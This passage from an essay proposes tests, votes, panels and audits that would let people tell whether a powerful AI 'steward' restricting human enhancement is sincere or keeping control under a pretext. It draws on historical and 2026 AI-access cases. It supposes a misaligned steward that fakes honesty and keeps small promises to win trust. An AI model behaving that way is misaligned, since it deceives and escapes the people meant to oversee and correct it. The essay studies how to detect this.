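### Changes that need wide agreement

A majority vote on how to act on the auditors' findings is much safer than leaving the decision to anyone who feels confident. In the model used by Bostrom and colleagues, if five people have the ordinary errors described earlier, there is about a 58% chance that at least one wrongly favours removing the safeguard, but only about a 3% chance that a majority does. The advantage shrinks if the voters share the same mistakes.

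Requiring everyone to agree would go too far, because any member could then block a good change. Suppose the steward, the auditors and an elected assembly each had a veto and an independent 16% chance of rejecting a good change. Together they would block about 40% of good changes.

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Similarly, a third of voters might be able to pause one of the steward's policies, while replacing the steward might require two thirds in each of two votes held several years apart. The lower threshold should apply only to policies that people can safely stop and restart, so it shouldn't apply to the monitoring, where a pause of even a week could be disastrous.

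The refusal of enhancement could also expire unless people voted to renew it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends expiry clauses like this for major new laws and institutions, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. He also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the United States in the project, and definitive agreements replaced them nine years later.

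A steward could put its refusal to a vote every 10 years, after the auditors had reported on whether the danger remained. People could then end the restriction soon after the reason for it had gone, which the AI Nanny's fixed 200-year term would not allow. Renewal might become a formality, as it has with Britain's income tax, but requiring a larger majority for each renewal than for the last would make that less likely.

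## How to tell a prudent restriction from a pretext for keeping control

People voting every 10 years on whether to renew a refusal would need to know whether the danger is serious enough to justify it, and whether the danger is the steward's real reason for refusing. A stated security reason can be true and still be a pretext if something else keeps the restriction in place. A steward that wanted to stay in charge could point to 80 real would-be destroyers, and it would keep refusing even after it had found a way to stop them.

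Human rights courts have long experience deciding whether a danger justifies a restriction, but working out why a restriction stays in place requires investigating how the restricting party behaves.

### The proportionality test

When a government restricts someone's rights, many courts ask whether the restriction is proportionate to its purpose. The test began in German legal doctrine, according to Trykhlib, and its classic form, as Pirker lays it out, has four parts:

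- The restriction has a legitimate aim, such as saving lives.
- It is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim.
- It is necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well.
- It strikes a fair balance, so that the public gains more than the restricted person loses.

Trykhlib adds that the authority has to prove that its restriction is needed. If a biologist asked a steward for a better memory, the steward would therefore have to show why her request was dangerous. She would not have to prove that she was harmless, which nobody could do.

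Each part of the test would rule out some refusals. Staying in power is not a legitimate aim in itself. Refusing enhancement in one country is not a suitable means of preventing harm if people can get it in the next. The Scottish Human Rights Commission's *The proportionality principle explained* sums up the principle as "don't use a sledgehammer to crack a nut" and suggests checking for blanket policies. A steward would have a blanket policy if it refused everyone a pill for remembering names because a few people might run a hundred copies of themselves.

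The necessity test is hard to apply because milder measures rarely work equally well. Suppose that refusing all enhancement would leave a 0.10% yearly risk of human extinction, and that guarding against harmful acts, a much less restrictive option, would leave a risk of 0.15%. The refusal passes the necessity test because it is slightly more effective. It probably passes the balance test too, since a difference of 0.05 percentage points among 8 billion people comes to 4 million expected deaths a year. But the steward produced both estimates, and a tiny error in either could wipe out the difference. When the possible loss is this large, the results of both tests depend almost entirely on figures that nobody else can check.

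Courts are sometimes more lenient than the classic test suggests. *Human Rights as Balancing Tools* (Christoffersen, 2013) cites *James and Others*, a 1986 European Court of Human Rights judgment on a British law that let long-term leaseholders buy out their landlords. The court held that the availability of a milder alternative did not by itself make the law unjustified, and it deferred to the legislature. That deference makes some sense for a parliament, because voters can remove it, but much less for a steward they cannot remove.

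Christoffersen also lists a rule that a restriction must not destroy the essence of a right, however great the benefits. No court has recognised a right to a tenfold gain in intelligence, so the rule applies here only by analogy. It still distinguishes making someone wait five years for enhancement from refusing it to them for life, no matter how many deaths the steward expects the restriction to prevent.

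### Four tests of honesty

A steward could pass the proportionality test by inventing its figures. People can test its honesty by checking whether the restriction works as it would if the stated reason were the real one.

The steward should say what would end the restriction, in terms that other people can verify. It must be possible to meet the condition while the restriction lasts, so "not until people can follow my reasoning" is unacceptable if they would need enhancement to follow it. "Not until the new screening system has stopped 10,000 mock attacks in a row" would be acceptable, provided someone other than the steward runs the attacks.

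Independent reviewers, whom the steward did not choose and cannot dismiss, should examine the restriction regularly, perhaps with the help of enhanced auditors. They should also have the power to end it. Without that power, they can criticize the steward but not correct it, and it still dominates everyone else.

**Equal application.** If greater intelligence is dangerous, restrictions on it should apply equally to the steward's supporters and critics. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 critics apply for enhancement with similar records, and the steward approves 60 of the supporters and 30 of the critics. If it were treating both groups alike, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Anyone with a list of the decisions could check this without secret evidence. Some exemptions are reasonable, such as early enhancement for people building defences, but critics who do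 the same work should qualify too.

If a restriction is prudent, other people should be able to see the evidence for the danger and challenge it. They might find that the steward has overestimated the danger, or that the restriction covers abilities unrelated to it.

An honest steward could fail one of these tests for a while. In an emergency, it might have to act before anyone could review its decision, which would excuse a missing review for a month but hardly for 10 years. But it might have good reason to resist inspection for as long as the danger lasts.

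### When the reasons are too dangerous to publish

Suppose a steward refuses to enhance biologists because a gifted one could make a deadly virus from ordinary laboratory supplies. Publishing the method would prove the steward right, but it would also show anyone who wanted to cause mass destruction how to make the virus. An honest steward would therefore keep the details secret, and a dishonest steward with no such evidence would also disclose nothing and give the same excuse.

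In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The security expert Alex Stamos said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

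Anthropic and Stamos may well have been right, but they could not rule out that officials had evidence they were unable to share. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the government lifted its restrictions within three weeks and that Anthropic prepared to restore access from 1 July. This did not show who was right, since a government might lift an order because the order was mistaken or because the danger had passed.

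A steward can usually reveal part of what it knows. In an open letter criticising Anthropic's restricted release of an earlier model, cablepull wrote, "Withholding operational detail is not the same thing as avoiding scrutiny." The steward in the virus example could publish its estimate of the number of people at risk, the abilities that would make an attack possible, and the kind of defence that would let it stop refusing. Even this would give attackers some information. If the steward refused requests from biologists and granted those from musicians, attackers would learn where to look.

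The steward could also show later that it had not changed its reasons for refusing. On the day of the refusal, it would write them down and publish a hash of the document. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the text, which reveals practically nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters a word. Once the danger had passed, the steward would publish the full document so that people could check that it matched the hash. A match would not show that the reasons were good, and a steward skilled enough at cryptography might be able to forge one.

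If a danger could last decades, people would want someone to see the evidence sooner. The steward could show the evidence in private to a trusted panel, which would examine it and publish only a verdict. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where special advocates see secret evidence against a person but generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards.

A larger panel is more likely to leak the secret. If each member has an independent 1% chance a year of leaking it, a panel of 12 has about a 70% chance of a leak over 10 years (1 − 0.99^120), compared with about 26% for a panel of three. But three people are easier to bribe or mislead than 12. The steward could ease this tradeoff by dividing the evidence so that no member sees a complete recipe, though members might then be unable to tell whether the parts fit together.

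Even a perfect panel would have to do more than confirm the danger, because a steward that wanted to stay in power could use a real virus as a pretext. The panel should also check whether the refusal is broader than the danger justifies. If only a few skills in molecular biology make the virus possible, the virus gives the steward no reason to refuse enhancement to lawyers and journalists, who are also the people most likely to investigate the steward.

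### Four restrictions compared

The tests are easier to assess when we know how a restriction turned out. One of the following cases involves denying people an education, two involve denying them self-rule, and one involves limiting access to AI.

| Restriction | Stated reason | Who decided | End condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina's ban on teaching enslaved people to read (1830) | Literacy leads to rebellion | The state legislature | None | It lasted until the end of slavery |
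| British mandate over Iraq | Iraq could not yet stand alone | The League of Nations, with Britain in charge on the ground | Ability to stand alone | Independence in 1932 |
| South African mandate over South West Africa | A sparse or remote population, best governed as part of a neighbour | The League of Nations, then in practice South Africa | None stated | Independence as Namibia in 1990, after decades of defiance |
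| Vetted access to AI models (2026) | Attackers could misuse the models | AI companies, and at times the US government | Better safeguards, or the end of a review | Companies released some models within weeks and kept others for vetted users |

### North Carolina's ban on teaching enslaved people to read

North Carolina's 1830 law against teaching enslaved people to read and write, reprinted by NC ANCHOR, opens with a security reason. According to the law, such teaching tends "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and to produce rebellion, to the injury of the state's citizens. The state had already banned such teaching in 1818. The Equal Justice Initiative describes the stricter 1830 law as one of the Southern states' responses to a pamphlet by David Walker, a Black abolitionist who urged enslaved people to resist.

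The legislators' fear was probably sincere. In August 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher who could read, led a rebellion in Virginia in which more than 50 white people died. But preventing rebellion was not a legitimate aim here, because it meant keeping people enslaved. The legislature could have removed the main cause of rebellion by freeing them. A steward might make the same mistake if it refused to enhance people because they would use their new abilities to resist its rule. Before treating their resistance as a danger, it would have to ask whether they were right to resist.

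The ban also fails most of the tests of honesty. It had no end condition, and the people it restricted had no say in reviewing it. The penalties depended on the teacher's status. A white teacher faced a fine of $100 to $200 or imprisonment, a free Black teacher 20 to 39 lashes, and an enslaved teacher 39 lashes. If the danger came from enslaved people being able to read, it would have been the same whoever taught them. The law also allowed teaching enslaved people "the use of figures", presumably because owners found arithmetic useful.

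The law does pass one test, openness, because the legislature printed its reason at the top. So openness is not enough if nobody who can change the restriction will listen to the people it harms.

South Carolina passed a similar law in 1834. In 1848 the judge John Belton O'Neall wrote in *The Negro Law of South Carolina* that it had grown out of "a feverish state of excitement" that had since subsided, and he hoped the state would repeal it. O'Neall was not an abolitionist, and he wanted slaveholders to be "wise, humane and fearless masters". The ban outlasted the alarm he described, as we would expect if the alarm was not the main reason for keeping it.

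### Iraq and South West Africa

After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the administration of other states, called mandatories. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, which set the rules, describes the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. That reason is mostly paternalist, but the article also contains security rules. In some territories, for example, mandatories could give the inhabitants military training only for police work and local defence.

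Under Article 22, certain former Ottoman communities were to receive advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone", and their wishes were to be a principal consideration in the choice of mandatory. The article had no such clause for South West Africa, which the mandatory could govern as an integral part of its own territory. In both cases the mandatory had to send the League an annual report, which a permanent commission examined.

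Iraq became independent in 1932, after Britain argued that the country was ready and the League of Nations' mandates commission examined the case. The process appeared to be a model of pacing, with a condition, an outside reviewer and an end. The League's assembly called the result "complete independence" in its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946). The Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932* gives a more sceptical account, in which Iraq was the only one of 14 mandates to become independent while still under the League's authority, and Britain kept crucial economic concessions and military rights by agreement with Iraqi nationalist leaders. A steward could similarly grant enhancement on schedule while keeping the ability to reverse it.

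South Africa, which governed South West Africa under a League of Nations mandate with no end date, soon rejected review too. According to the United Nations' *Historical background*, it refused in 1946 to place the territory under the new UN trusteeship system, and announced in 1949 that it would send no more information. It argued that the mandate had lapsed when the League dissolved. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 1950, and the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the court found by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave.

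South Africa offered the court more evidence about its policies and proposed a vote in the territory, to be supervised jointly by South Africa and the court. The court declined both offers. It held that South Africa's official policy of racial separation was undisputed and denied fundamental human rights, so it needed no further evidence. A steward that had lost an argument about its right to rule might make similar offers, and people would be wise to ask who would collect the evidence and count the votes.

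South Africa kept control of Namibia for 19 years after the ruling. Namibia became independent in 1990, after a settlement that also involved the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola. In the meantime, a UN council had founded an institute in Zambia to train Namibians to run their own country, which South Africa would have done itself if it had been preparing them for self-rule.

Two cases cannot show that the wording of Article 22 caused the difference, because Iraq and South West Africa differed in many other ways and Britain had its own reasons for leaving. But South Africa's refusal to report was an early warning, 41 years before South West Africa became independent. An honest trustee loses little by sending an annual report, so refusing to send one is strong evidence that a trustee has something to hide. The case also shows the limits of review without enforcement. South Africa kept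 the territory for decades although most of the world's states opposed it, and a steward with decisive power would face no state stronger than itself.

### Vetted access to dangerous AI models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not generally release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Instead, it gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to the developer Simon Willison's (2026) summary, the company reasoned that the model was so good at this work that the software industry needed time to prepare.

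Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic was pacing access, and it said that general release of such abilities would have to wait for "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, which to its knowledge no AI developer yet had. Within 10 days it had released Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped to test Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The company still decided when the evidence was good enough, although outsiders had supplied some of it.

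OpenAI focused more on checking who its users were. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot scheme in February. By April, the company was planning to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Passing the checks did not always bring much more freedom. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two levels of access for vetted defenders in August. In tests, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol model responded to 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, the lower-level version to 2%, and a special model for the higher level to 95%. Judging such a scheme requires knowing what approved users can do, as well as how many there are.

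Some delays ended quickly. OpenAI paused its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after the model reached critical hacking ability in testing, then released it about a month later (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026). OpenAI limited the released version to defensive work and planned to open the advanced functions to defenders in stages (ITmedia NEWS, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開*, 2026). In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for research into software flaws (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

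Critics suspected Anthropic of self-interest. Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out that the company was using its own safety research to justify its own restrictions, with no outside judge, while charging partners for access. Cablepull objected that a closed commercial consortium does not represent the public interest, and wanted universities and other neutral parties involved. ABI Research reported that rivals including OpenAI also criticised the restricted release, and that it largely excluded the European Union.

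The payments are weak evidence of a pretext. A company can profit from scarcity and from a reputation for having a uniquely powerful product, but Anthropic also gave up the income it could have earned by selling Mythos to everyone. There is also reason to doubt OpenAI's criticism, since OpenAI was a competitor and later delayed a model of its own. The lack of an outside judge is a better objection because it applies whatever Anthropic's motives were.

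The government was not a good judge either. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. AsiaOne reports that Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by mid-July the administration was dictating who could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's own selection of Glasswing partners would not meet that standard, though a company that declines to sell something restricts access less than a government that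 forbids the sale.

The companies also had trouble applying restrictions equally, because their own staff usually have the freest access to a restricted model. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that in many cases companies had not put safeguards on models they used internally. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover internal use as well as public releases. Outside review was also uncertain. Reports in September suggested that both companies would deny the UK institute access to new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), although the institute published tests of two Astra models in December.

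Rivals limit how long any of these restrictions can last. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If one of those models is free to download, attackers can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Restricting Mythos would then no longer be suitable, because it would keep the ability from law-abiding users but not from attackers. Until then, the restriction gives defenders time to fix flaws. It could provide less protection against biological misuse, because nobody can patch the human immune system in a day, as a company can patch software.

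Rivals therefore limit how long a company can keep a restriction, and the company cannot extend that limit. They also make a pretext less profitable, because customers can go elsewhere. A steward with decisive power has no rivals, so its restrictions could last indefinitely unless it kept its own promises to end them or its reviewers ended them. Some AI employees already fear that certain models may be too powerful ever to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If companies acted on that fear, they would withhold those models instead of pacing their release.

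### How much a kept promise proves

People under a steward would not know how their own case would turn out, but they could update their beliefs along the way. Suppose they start with a 50% probability that the steward is aligned. An aligned steward would refuse enhancement at first 90% of the time, and a misaligned one 99% of the time. After a refusal, the probability that the steward is aligned is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.495), or about 48%, so the refusal gives them almost no evidence about which kind of steward they have.

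Now suppose the steward promised to lift the refusal in 10 years if a new screening system passed its tests, and the system passes. Assume an aligned steward would lift the refusal on schedule 80% of the time, since an honest problem might sometimes cause a delay, and a misaligned one would do so 10% of the time. The probability that the steward is aligned then rises from 48% to 88% if it keeps its promise and falls to 17% if it doesn't.

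The large rise depends on the assumption that a misaligned steward would usually break its promise. But if it is 1,000 times as capable as ordinary people, it might have no reason to, because it risks nothing by making them twice as clever and gains their trust. The table holds the aligned steward's chance of keeping its promise at 80% and varies the misaligned steward's.

| Chance that a misaligned steward keeps the promise | Probability of alignment if the steward keeps it | Probability of alignment if the steward breaks it |
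|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 17% |
| 40% | 65% | 23% |
| 70% | 51% | 38% |
| 80% | 48% | 48% |

In the bottom row, people learn nothing from what the steward does. Britain's departure from Iraq is a real example of a promise that required giving up less than it seemed to, because Britain kept the concessions and military rights it most wanted.

A long record of small kept promises is only limited evidence that a steward is aligned. Suppose that half of all misaligned stewards are impatient and keep each promise 10% of the time, while the other half are patient and keep small promises exactly as often as an aligned steward would. If the probability of alignment starts at 48%, one kept promise raises it to 62%, and a second raises it to 64%. Further kept promises can never raise it above 65%, because they rule out only the impatient stewards.

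To get past that ceiling, people need a promise that a patient misaligned steward would not want to keep. The steward could promise to give people enough power to remove it, but that could be disastrous if it was right about the danger. A better promise would be a serious threat to a misaligned steward but only a small burden to an aligned one. Letting auditors it did not choose examine its records comes close. An aligned steward would lose some time and accept a small risk of leaks, while a misaligned one would risk exposure. If a patient misaligned steward would agree to this only 10% of the time, and an aligned one 80%, agreement would raise the probability of alignment from 65% to about 94%.

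The auditors would still need outside sources of information, because without them a dishonest steward could again open its records at no risk. But the steward could keep this promise in the first year, before enhancing anyone except the auditors, so people would not have to wait 10 years for it.
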